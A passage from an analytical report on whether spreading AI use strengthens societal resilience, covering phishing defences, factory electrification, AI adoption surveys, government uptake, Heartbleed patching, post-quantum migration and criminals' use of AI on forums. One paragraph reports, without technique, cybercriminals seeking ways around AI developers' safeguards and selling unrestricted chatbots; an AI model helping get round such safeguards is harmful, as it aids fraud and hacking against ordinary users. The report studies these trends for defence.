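|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15,000 | 12% | 1,800 |
| Embedded training | 15,000 | 10.3% | 1,545 |
| Better filter | 7,500 | 12% | 900 |

The real numbers will differ, since many malicious emails are too crude to fool anyone. Halving a filter's errors may be expensive, and a stricter filter may also block more genuine messages. But the filter protects every employee, including those who close the training page within seconds.

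Some protections work even after a person has believed the lie. A security key that works only on the genuine website stops a fake login page from collecting a usable password. A finance department can require staff to call a supplier on a number already on file before changing the supplier's bank details. That rule works against both a clumsy email and a perfect imitation of the supplier's voice, and it works equally well if nobody at the company has ever used a chatbot.

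## How quickly AI reaches the organisations that need protection

A better email filter protects only the organisations that install it. For wide use of AI to make society more resilient, useful tools have to reach hospitals, water utilities, schools and town councils, as well as banks and software companies, before attackers get much stronger models. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread that far, largely because organisations had to change how they worked to benefit much from them.

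### The electrification of factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. At the turn of the century, steam engines still provided around 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

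Electric motors worked well long before then. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts hanging from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. The first factories to electrify mostly swapped the engine for a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but little had changed inside the building.

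The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on a single storey, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. But this required a new or rebuilt factory, and David and Wright argue that owners delayed mainly because it did not pay to scrap old plants that still ran. Rebuilding became more attractive as large regional utilities made power cheaper and the 1920s brought a boom in investment. Manufacturers' output relative to the labour and capital they used had been growing by less than 1% a year, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

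Some owners may have had less choice. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not. It linked delays in electrification to power transmission and financial markets. Owners could not electrify if power lines did not reach their factory or if they could not get a loan they needed.

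Both kinds of delay also affect AI adoption. A hospital that buys chatbot subscriptions but keeps all its old procedures has done roughly what the Taftville mill did. A small water utility with no technical staff or spare money is more like the factory without a power line.

### Adoption across countries

Electricity's slow spread was fairly typical. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, and adopted newer ones sooner. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years. Its estimates fall from 49 years for electricity to 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet.

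These lags are estimates of how long a technology took to arrive in a country, which the researchers infer from how its use grew afterwards. They do not show when it reached the country's small hospitals. Some of the shortest lags are also based on availability rather than use. Fink and colleagues put the lag for 4G mobile networks at 2 years, but they counted everyone living within range of a network, whether or not they used it.

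Developing economies get new technologies later and then use them less, on average at 53% of the intensity of advanced economies. The newest mobile networks are an exception, because many poorer countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. AI might spread the same way because people can use it on a phone they already own, but a utility with unreliable computers and no engineer would still have trouble using it for defence.

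Within a population, economists often describe diffusion with an S-shaped curve:

share that has adopted = final share / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *bt*))

Here *t* is time in years, *b* sets the speed and *a* shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Suppose, with invented figures, that all large and small organisations eventually adopt a tool, and at the same speed (*b* = 0.5), but the small ones are five years behind. When half the large organisations have the tool, about 8% of the small ones do. Two and a half years later, the shares are 78% and 22%. The gap has grown from 42 percentage points to 56, although the small organisations are still five years behind.

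The gap in adoption can therefore widen for a while even if everyone eventually catches up. But the five years matter a great deal if attackers use better models each year.

### Skills and institutions

Drawing on the history of general-purpose technologies, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more by spreading such a technology across many industries than by dominating the few that produce it. Spreading it takes "skill infrastructure", meaning education and training institutions that produce large numbers of competent engineers rather than a few brilliant inventors, and links between those engineers and ordinary firms.

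Ding thought the United States was better placed than China to build this infrastructure for AI, because its computer scientists and AI specialists were likely to be spread more widely through the economy. The argument depends on AI being a general-purpose technology on the scale of electricity, and Ding acknowledged that such forecasts are speculative.

The theory concerns national power and productivity, but it is also relevant to resilience. A country can have plenty of engineers but few in the organisations that most need protection, because a bank can outbid a school district for the same person. If Ding is right about skills, lower prices alone will not get AI into those organisations.

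Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an AI agent can do some of the work needed to adopt it, such as writing software that connects two old systems or converting a clinic's records to a usable format. This may weaken the comparison with electricity, because it could shorten the most expensive stage of adoption. Someone at the clinic still has to authorise the work, check it and take responsibility when it goes wrong.

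### How many organisations use AI

Estimates of AI adoption in 2026 range from a quarter of businesses to nearly nine in ten, depending on what researchers count. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks employers every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by a consultant who sells AI services to health care organisations, tracks the results.

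Other studies measure adoption through payments or survey different people. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the exact share. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys of American firms and workers.

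| What the researchers counted | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employers that used AI in the past two weeks | Late October 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | September 2026 | 56% | Benaich |
| Firms in four countries that actively use AI | Published early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US workforce employed at firms that have adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
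| US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US workers who used it at work every day in the past week | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat firm size. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ about 56% of the workforce. If 80% of these firms and 20% of smaller ones used AI, about 21% of firms would use it, but about 54% of people would work for a firm that did. Someone worried about thousands of small, exposed organisations needs the share of firms, because it counts each firm once, regardless of how many people it employs.

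The samples differ too. Ramp's data cover its own customers, who may be more willing than other businesses to buy new software. Benaich's figure of nearly nine in ten comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 36% of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census sample is much closer to the full range of American businesses, but only about 10% of the sampled businesses responded during the winter of 2025–26, when the bureau added detailed questions about AI.

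Changes to the Census question also make growth look faster than it was. In autumn 2023 the bureau asked about AI used in producing goods or services, and 3.8% of businesses said yes (Breaux and Dinlersoz, 2023, *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services*). In November 2025 it widened the question to cover AI used in any business function. Eleven months later, following an executive order, it changed the wording again, to "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Between November 2025 and early October 2026, while the wording stayed the same, adoption rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. This was rapid growth, but far less than the sixfold increase suggested by a comparison with 2023.

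Firms that use AI often make limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the detailed Census questions to show that 57% of adopting firms used AI in no more than three business functions. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, but the executives expected noticeable effects over the next three.

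AI use can also spread through an organisation without its leaders deciding to adopt it. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Those workers may be learning something, but a firm that has not noticed them using AI is unlikely to have changed its procedures.

People have tried AI much faster than factories took up electricity. By November 2025, three years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, two in five American workers were using generative AI at work, while electricity took about 36 years to supply half of factory power. But these figures aren't directly comparable, because the electricity figure measures how much of the work electricity did, while the AI figure includes workers who asked a chatbot a single question. Daily use, at 12%, is a closer comparison, and 1.5 hours of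 use is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Hours of use may understate AI's role, though, because an agent can keep working after the person who started it stops.

### Who adopts first

Large firms are the most likely to use AI. In the six Census surveys up to early October 2026, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, according to figures that Willison compiled. The share was 27.9% among firms with 50 to 99 employees and 21.1% among those with five to nine, but slightly higher, at 23.3%, among those with one to four. Allen notes that younger firms, which tend to be small, are active users of AI. Some of the smallest firms using AI may therefore be new companies that built their work around it from the start, which a forty-year-old clinic with eight staff could not have done.

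Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI adoption grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

AI use is highest in industries whose staff mostly work with information. In May 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% in retail. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* also ranks professional services and education among the leaders nationally, while agriculture, transport and construction lag. Bonney and colleagues found that firms with better commercial performance use AI more broadly, which leaves struggling firms behind. AI may have helped the stronger firms succeed, or their success may have given them the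 money to try it.

This order of adoption only partly matches the order that would most improve resilience. Banks adopt early, and a successful attack on a bank could do great damage, but banks already spend heavily on security. Transport businesses adopt late, although a port or railway that stops working can disrupt the rest of the economy.

Health care is harder to classify. In the last Census survey of October 2026, 25.3% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, almost the same as the national figure. But the category ranges from child care centres to doctors' offices, and nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Many hospitals probably use AI more than average because they are large employers, but a small rural hospital may have more in common with a nursing home than with a big-city hospital.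 The organisations in greatest need of help are scattered across the economy, and the average for their sector may not reflect their use of AI.

The Census survey covers businesses with employees, so it leaves out much of the public sector, including public school districts, town councils and publicly owned water systems. Its figures for education describe only private companies, and high adoption among tutoring companies would not protect a school district's student records.

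### Government as a slow adopter

Governments need protection because they hold systems and records that attackers want and because other organisations depend on them in an emergency. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US federal government is falling behind private companies in its use of AI and could lose the ability to respond to the problems AI causes.

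Vaintrob gives several reasons for the delay: too few technical staff, complicated purchasing rules, old computer systems, scattered data, and officials who risk much by trying something new and gain little if it works. Companies, by contrast, face competitors who will replace them if they don't change. Profits and experience from one AI project also make their next one easier. If AI capabilities are growing at an accelerating rate, a government that stays two years behind will fall further behind in capability each year.

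A government that is behind on AI adoption cannot catch up once a crisis has started, because buying systems, vetting and training staff, and updating sensitive databases all take time. Vaintrob's examples of useful preparation are a cybersecurity agency that continuously tests for vulnerabilities and a standards agency that can quickly test new AI systems. Vaintrob also warns that slow adoption can lead to reckless adoption. An agency that puts off AI for years and then has to introduce it in an emergency will have little time to test it and little experience of what can go wrong.

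The objection is that adoption makes a government dependent on the companies that supply its AI. Whoever controls an agency's AI could influence the agency's decisions or gain access to its data, and officials who cannot do their jobs without a company's product may hesitate to regulate that company. Vaintrob accepts this risk but argues that waiting could make it worse, because a government that adopts late will have less bargaining power and fewer staff able to supervise a supplier. This argument is convincing if early adoption builds expertise inside the government, but not if agencies hand the work to contractors.

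Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 federal agencies disclosed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times the total in 2023. Contractors helped develop 72% of the uses that were in full operation and for which agencies disclosed the developer. Among projects not yet in operation, in-house development and contracting were about equally common. This difference may mean that agencies are gaining expertise, or that they can build prototypes but need contractors to put them into service.

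Staffing is more worrying. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the federal government has listed since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Brookings found only 160 listings since the start of 2025 for full-time roles explicitly requiring AI expertise. Cuts to the federal workforce in early 2025 may also have removed recently hired specialists, who were easier to dismiss.

Five large agencies accounted for more than half of all reported uses of AI. Large agencies averaged 211 uses each in 2025, up from 114 a year earlier, while small agencies (those with fewer than 1,000 employees) averaged five, up from four. The 11 small agencies that reported any uses contributed 2% of the total.

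These counts are rough because agencies report their own uses, and a small trial counts the same as a system that processes benefits for millions of people. Small agencies also have fewer tasks to automate. Still, many local governments have fewer employees and less money than a small federal agency, so they probably face the same difficulties more severely.

Nearly 60% of the federal projects for which agencies gave a stage were still pilots or had not reached deployment. Of the "high-impact" uses already in operation, which form the main basis for important decisions, more than 85% lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. The government has thus been slow to adopt AI, but apparently not very careful in some of its most consequential uses.

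The federal budget process makes it especially hard for agencies to respond to new threats, because it begins a year and a half before the financial year in which an agency can spend the money. Attackers could therefore get a dangerous new capability from an open-weight model long before an agency has funds to defend against it. The Technology Modernization Fund is a more flexible source of money and has paid for more than 60 projects, but applying to it is demanding.

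Vaintrob recommends better pay for technical staff, simpler purchasing and modern data systems, which would make adoption faster and safer. Because the government may not do this in time, Vaintrob also suggests preparing teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow in a crisis, and private or foreign substitutes for essential government functions. These substitutes would provide resilience without requiring the government to adopt AI.

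### Office work and defence

None of these adoption figures measures how many organisations use AI to protect themselves. In the Census data, firms that have adopted AI most often use it for sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Workers mostly use generative AI to write or edit, search for information and analyse documents. An organisation can use AI in all these ways without anyone checking its network for intruders.

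IT is the closest of these functions to security, so it allows a crude estimate. If 18% of firms use AI and 41% of those use it in IT, then about 7% of all firms use AI in IT. Only some of them will be using it for security, since IT also includes writing code and technical support for staff.

The estimate could still understate how many firms AI protects. A firm may use antivirus software that relies on AI without thinking of it as AI, or pay a security company that uses AI on its behalf. In either case, the firm might not tell the Census Bureau that it uses AI in IT.

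Using AI for office work could indirectly help organisations defend themselves. A town council that introduces AI to answer residents' letters may sort out its data, learn to judge suppliers' claims and hire someone technical, all of which could later help it adopt a security tool. This is probably the strongest argument that ordinary adoption prepares organisations for later threats. But it applies only to organisations that make these changes, and a council can buy a chatbot subscription without making any.

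High adoption across the economy shows that AI is affordable and that many people are willing to use it, and it may attract companies to develop security products. It does not show that exposed organisations have installed those products or have staff to act on their warnings. Low adoption does not prove weakness either, because for a clinic with eight staff, how well its software suppliers use AI may matter more than whether the clinic uses it.

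## How quickly security fixes and protections spread

A clinic that relies on a supplier for its software stays exposed to a flaw until the supplier releases a fix and someone installs it. If that takes months, better tools for finding flaws may mainly help attackers in the meantime. Researchers were measuring these delays long before AI models could find serious flaws, and their results give some idea of how quickly a new protection is likely to spread.

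### From discovery to installation

In 2014 Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption software OpenSSL, let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and private encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs how the fix spread and estimates that the flaw initially affected 24 to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites.

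A Google employee found the flaw on 21 March, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Google told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April, and a security firm independently found the flaw the next day. On 7 April, the developers released a fix and the flaw became public. A few large companies had received private warnings, but others, including the network equipment maker Cisco, learned of the flaw from the public announcement and could only then start preparing updates for their customers. The first attack that Durumeric and colleagues detected came less than 22 hours after the announcement.

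Writing the patch is rarely the slowest step. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) studied 1,593 flaws and found that patching began within a week of the flaw becoming public for 77% of them. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* warns that writing patches could get slower because developers now have to sort through large numbers of AI-written bug reports.

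Releasing a patch is more complicated when several products contain the same code. Nappa and colleagues found 80 flaws that each affected two programs, and the two patches typically came out 11 days apart. During that gap, an attacker could study the first patch to learn how to attack the second program.

Organisations then have to decide when to install the patch. Many companies turn off automatic updates so they can test each one first. This is sensible if a faulty update could stop a hospital's equipment, but it leaves the flaw open in the meantime. Some equipment has no practical way to receive a patch. More than two weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, Durumeric and colleagues found 588,686 vulnerable machines on the public internet, and 56% were embedded devices, meaning computers built into other equipment. Their owners probably had no way to patch many of them at the time.

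Operators may still have work to do after installing a patch. Attackers could have used Heartbleed to steal a site's private key, so security experts advised operators to create a new key and replace the certificate that proves the site's identity. Of the servers that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73% had the patch within a month, but only 10% of vulnerable sites had replaced their certificates. Of those, 14% reused the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection.

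### The slow tail

All but five of the 100 most popular websites had patched the Heartbleed vulnerability within 24 hours, and all of the top 500 had within 48. But patching across the top million slowed sharply after about two weeks, and 3% of the encrypted sites were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement. *Despite patching efforts 300K servers are still vulnerable to Heartbleed* (Constantin, 2014) reports that operators fixed almost 300,000 servers in the first month and only about 9,000 in the next.

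Personal computers were patched more slowly. Nappa and colleagues used five years of records from 8.4 million Windows computers to see when people stopped running vulnerable versions of ten common programs, including web browsers and document readers. Patches took a median of 45 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers. Only 28% of patches reached 95% of the vulnerable computers before the study ended.

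For 54 of the flaws, the researchers could date the first known exploit. When it appeared, typically no more than 14% of the computers were protected against the flaw. The rest were open to attack, but the figure doesn't show how many were successfully attacked, and antivirus software and other defences may have stopped some attacks. The records end in 2012 and come only from users of Symantec's security products who agreed to share data, so they may not represent other users or today's software.

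Google's Chrome browser updated itself automatically from its first version, but a typical Chrome patch still took 246 days to reach 90% of the computers in a study by Nappa and colleagues. An earlier study had found 97% of Chrome browsers updated within 21 days. The results differ mainly because the earlier study counted only browsers in active use, while the later one included copies that people had installed and forgotten. Nappa and colleagues showed that forgotten programs can be dangerous too, because a malicious browser add-on could replace part of an up-to-date Adobe Reader with a vulnerable part from an old copy on the same computer.

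### Patching and attack times in 2026

Organisations have recently been fixing a smaller share of known security flaws, and taking longer to do it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) tracked flaws on a US government list of those known to have been used by attackers. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop. In 31% of breaches, attackers first got in by exploiting a software flaw, which made this the most common way in.

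Defenders seem to be working at least as hard as before, even though fixes are falling behind. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon, in which each flaw on each machine is a separate case. Four weeks after a flaw joined the government's list, 35% of cases were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. The median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days, and organisations closed more cases than ever, but the number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Some of this growth may reflect a longer list or more machines under observation, so it does not mean that attacks increased nearly eightfold.

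Attackers have also become faster. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigates break-ins for its clients, estimates that in 2025 attackers first exploited a flaw an average of seven days before a patch existed (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). In 2018 the average was 63 days after the patch, and in 2024 it was one day before, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

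The average can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after their patches and a tenth 115 days before its patch, the average would also be minus seven days. The average also leaves out flaws that attackers never exploit, which are the majority. Patches still matter after an early attack because more attackers can follow. Help Net Security describes a flaw that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more exploited afterwards.

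Verizon, Mandiant and Qualys all sell security services or software, so they benefit if customers feel they are falling behind. Qualys goes furthest, arguing that only automated repair, which it wants to sell, can close the gap. Yet their figures don't support the claim that AI has already transformed hacking. Verizon's data end in November 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Kutscher attributes the vast majority of that year's successful break-ins to basic human and organisational failures. Organisations were already falling behind before attackers could download models like GLM-5.3.

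### A race between two speeds

A simple model shows what happens if AI speeds up attackers, defenders or both. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive a patch every *h* days. The share still exposed *t* days after the patch comes out is

share exposed = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If *h* is 30 days and attacks begin on day 5 (*t* = 5), 89% of machines are still exposed at that point. If AI halves both *h* and *t*, the share is still 89%, because it depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*. If AI speeds up only the attackers, so that attacks begin on day 1, the share rises to 98%.

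Halving both times does reduce the average exposure across all machines once attacks have begun, from about 39 days to 19. That would help little against a self-spreading worm that hit every vulnerable machine on the first day, but a criminal gang that breaks into organisations one by one would have half as long to work. If attacks begin a week before the patch, shortening the patching half-life from 30 days to 15 would also cut average exposure, from about 50 days to 29.

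In the model so far, every machine eventually gets the patch. In the table below, 10% of machines never get it.

| Days since the patch | Exposed if all machines are patched in time (*h* = 30) | Exposed if 10% never are (*h* = 30) | Exposed if 10% never are (*h* = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| 5 | 89% | 90% | 81% |
| 30 | 50% | 55% | 33% |
| 90 | 13% | 21% | 11% |
| 180 | 2% | 11% | 10% |

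Machines that never get patched hardly matter in the first week, but after six months they make up most of the machines still exposed. Faster patching elsewhere doesn't protect them. If they belong to water utilities and small hospitals, even a late attack can do a lot of damage.

Real patching also slows down over time. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* reports that 63% of the critical flaws in Qualys's data were still open after a week. If organisations had kept fixing the same share of the remaining flaws each week, about 16% would have been open after four weeks, but 35% were. The 63% and 35% figures may not be measured from exactly the same day, but the difference between 16% and 35% is large enough to suggest that some organisations patch quickly and others hardly at all. Qualys puts the long tail of unfixed cases at 9%.

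### Defaults, platforms and individual care

Protections tend to spread fastest when one company can deliver them to everyone. The table below compares several. The Windows and Chrome figures come from earlier studies that Nappa and colleagues review.

| Protection | How quickly it spread | Who had to act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows updates, once automatic by default | Reached 80% of users within a day | Microsoft | Nappa and colleagues |
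| Chrome updates | Reached 97% of browsers in use within 21 days | Google | Nappa and colleagues |
| Heartbleed patch | Reached 73% of the remaining vulnerable servers in a month | Each server's operator | Durumeric and colleagues |
| New certificates after Heartbleed | Reached 10% of vulnerable sites in a month | Each site's operator, as an extra step | Durumeric and colleagues |
| Stronger passwords and correct permissions on suppliers' cloud accounts | Took almost eight months to fix half the problems | Each supplier | Verizon |

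The protections in the table differ in difficulty as well as in who had to act, so the table alone does not prove that automatic delivery made some of them spread faster. Comparisons within the same product are more convincing. The share of Windows users who had installed every patch rose from under 5% to 90% after Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default. Nappa and colleagues found that patches took 27 days to reach half of computers when programs updated silently and 41 days when users had to take part. Some of these programs switched to silent updates during the study, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the difference.

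Users' own care made a larger difference than silent updates. Computers with specialist security-analysis software, presumably owned by experts, took 18 days to reach the halfway point in patching, compared with 45 for users in general. But only 369 of the 8.4 million computers studied had such software. It would be very hard to get millions of people to behave like security analysts, whereas a software company can turn on automatic updates for all of them in a single release.

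A few companies also sped up the response to Heartbleed. Between 22 and 23 April, the share of the internet's encrypted servers that were vulnerable fell from 4.6% to 2.6%, mostly because a handful of hosting companies patched their machines. When Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, decided to cancel all its customers' certificates, the company that had issued them cancelled more than 56,000 in two days. Individual operators had been cancelling theirs slowly or not at all. Cloudflare had hesitated because it estimated that distributing the longer list of cancelled certificates would cost about $400,000 a month.

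Contacting operators directly also led more of them to patch. Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues emailed a randomly chosen half of the contacts for servers that were still vulnerable, excluding embedded devices. Eight days later, 39.5% of this half had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the other half, who had not yet been emailed, a relative increase of 47%. This suggests that many operators were able to patch but had been unaware of the problem or inattentive. A government could probably send such warnings cheaply, although about 60% of those contacted had still not begun patching.

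News of attacks can have a similar effect. Nappa and colleagues describe a second wave of patching for a flaw in Adobe's Flash software, shortly after attacks on it surged. Researchers saw the same pattern with the Code Red and Slapper worms in the early 2000s. This somewhat supports the idea that societies learn from harm, but the learning is narrow. Heartbleed did not lead more sites to adopt forward secrecy, which protects past messages even if someone later steals the site's key. In May 2014, 44% of the connections that researchers monitored used it, and its use then stopped growing until at least August.

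Website encryption spread through both voluntary choices and outside pressure. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) tracked the use of HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, using data from the Chrome and Firefox browsers and scans of websites. The number of top websites using it by default doubled between early 2016 and early 2017. By February 2017 most desktop browsing was encrypted.

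Several changes had made encryption easier for websites to adopt or given them more reason to use it. Let's Encrypt, a free service, automated getting certificates, and more than 20 million of its certificates were active by January 2017. Google ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in search results, and both browsers began warning people before they typed a password into an unencrypted page. The US government required encryption on federal sites. Felt and colleagues did not separate the effects of these measures, so their study cannot show which mattered most.

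Estimates of how far encryption had spread depended on what the researchers counted. If someone starts from an encrypted Google results page and opens nine unencrypted results in new tabs, 10% of their page loads are encrypted. If they return to Google with the back button after each result instead, the figure is about 50%. Counting websites instead of visits gave a much less favourable result, because half of the top sites did not encrypt by default and most less popular sites did not support encryption at all. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Savage and Voelker, 2018) also attributes most encrypted browsing to a minority of popular sites.

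Large platforms thus protect most users sooner than they protect most organisations. An employee of a small town council, for example, probably has an up-to-date browser and visits mainly encrypted sites, while the council's own website and records system may be years out of date. Whether the employee uses a chatbot makes little difference to either.

### The switch to post-quantum encryption

A much larger fix is now under way, to replace some of the most widely used encryption. That encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could. The American standards agency, NIST, has published "post-quantum" standards based on different problems. In July 2026, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026) said the world was in the middle of a historic transition to such methods.

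AI has since made the transition more urgent. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised an immediate move to post-quantum encryption. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the government first and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

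Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027, and plan to finish critical systems earlier. So even two wealthy technology companies that know exactly what the weaknesses are expect to need months. A small utility has less money and expertise, and does not know which of its systems are at risk.

In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large companies backed the government's call but set no deadline for the rest of the internet to switch. Neither the government's call nor the joint statement gives a figure for how much of the internet has already switched.

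Both ends of an encrypted connection have to use the same method, so a website gains little from upgrading until its visitors' browsers do too. The eight companies are unusually important because they include Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose software runs on most phones and personal computers, and Amazon and Cloudflare, which serve a large share of websites. By changing their defaults, they could move much ordinary web browsing to the new standards without users having to do anything, as browser makers already do with security updates. Owners of old equipment that cannot receive updates would still have to replace or disconnect it.

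An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them after learning how to break the encryption, so switching to stronger encryption in 2027 will not protect secrets sent in 2026. Late patching usually does not have this problem. Organisations may also have to switch more than once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes using Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in everyday use relied on HAWK when the attack was found, but the discovery is a reason to build systems whose encryption is easy to replace.

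Anthropic and OpenAI can give everyone else more time by keeping their methods secret, but only until another laboratory or a foreign government finds the same weaknesses. They acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. With Heartbleed, the second discovery came 12 days after the first.

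## Whether attackers or defenders have put AI to use first

Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses with models that nobody outside the two companies could use. Most attackers and defenders have to use more widely available AI, so it matters a lot which side does so first. Cybersecurity offers the best evidence on this because researchers can read criminals' forums, AI companies can see some of what their customers attempt, and software makers publish their fixes.

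### What criminals say on forums

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found that members of cybercrime forums were very interested in AI, but their adoption of it was patchy and mostly ineffective. The researchers selected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI or related terms from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts, which come from forums and chat channels where people discuss cybercrime. The selected discussions all began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. The researchers used software to sort them by topic and read about 3,200 of them closely.

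AI had caught on mainly in schemes that already relied on volume. Forum members used it to fill websites with text to earn advertising revenue, to run fake social media accounts and to chat with romance fraud victims. Small schemes, such as selling AI-written e-books, often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work.

Hacking had changed much less. Beginners could already get ready-made tools, which were more useful to them than AI-written code they did not know how to correct. Experienced programmers used chatbots in place of search engines and reference sheets, mostly for ordinary programming. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability. Some sellers advertised chatbots built for crime, but the apparent developers of one admitted it was just an unrestricted version of an ordinary chatbot.

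The researchers' explanation is largely economic. These businesses had more trouble moving money, managing customers and avoiding detection than writing code, which rarely held them back. They also had no outside investors to pay for experiments. AI developers' safeguards hindered them too. After late 2024, forum members complained that methods of getting around the safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models but found them slower and less capable.

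Hughes and colleagues extended the study to 10 July 2026 and found that forum members had begun using Claude widely for programming in January, about when legitimate programmers did. Beginners still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful out of it. Ordinary criminals thus seem to have adopted AI no sooner than legitimate businesses.

The forums also contain weak evidence that wide adoption protects people. Romance fraudsters reported that some potential victims had become more suspicious after seeing so much AI-generated material, and that others were turning to chatbots for companionship instead. This is only the fraudsters' impression, although they have a financial reason to notice. Some fraudsters were already adapting by giving more personal attention to fewer victims, so any protection may not last.

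*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), a study of fraud on the dark web, found even less discussion of AI. The researchers collected 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, an anonymous forum, up to January 2026. They assigned each community to a stage of fraud and searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the stage's total |
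|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and skills | 682 | 1.04% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| Stolen card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Forged identities | 30 | 0.18% |
| Defrauding banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering the proceeds | 5 | 0.04% |
| All stages | 1,102 | 0.30% |

Mentions of AI in communities where criminals share knowledge rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT, from 1.4 a month to 29.1. But AI first came up in the community about banks 18 months after the release, and in the one about money laundering 27 months after. Sundriyal and colleagues describe AI as saturating these communities, which seems too strong because only 1% of posts mention it.

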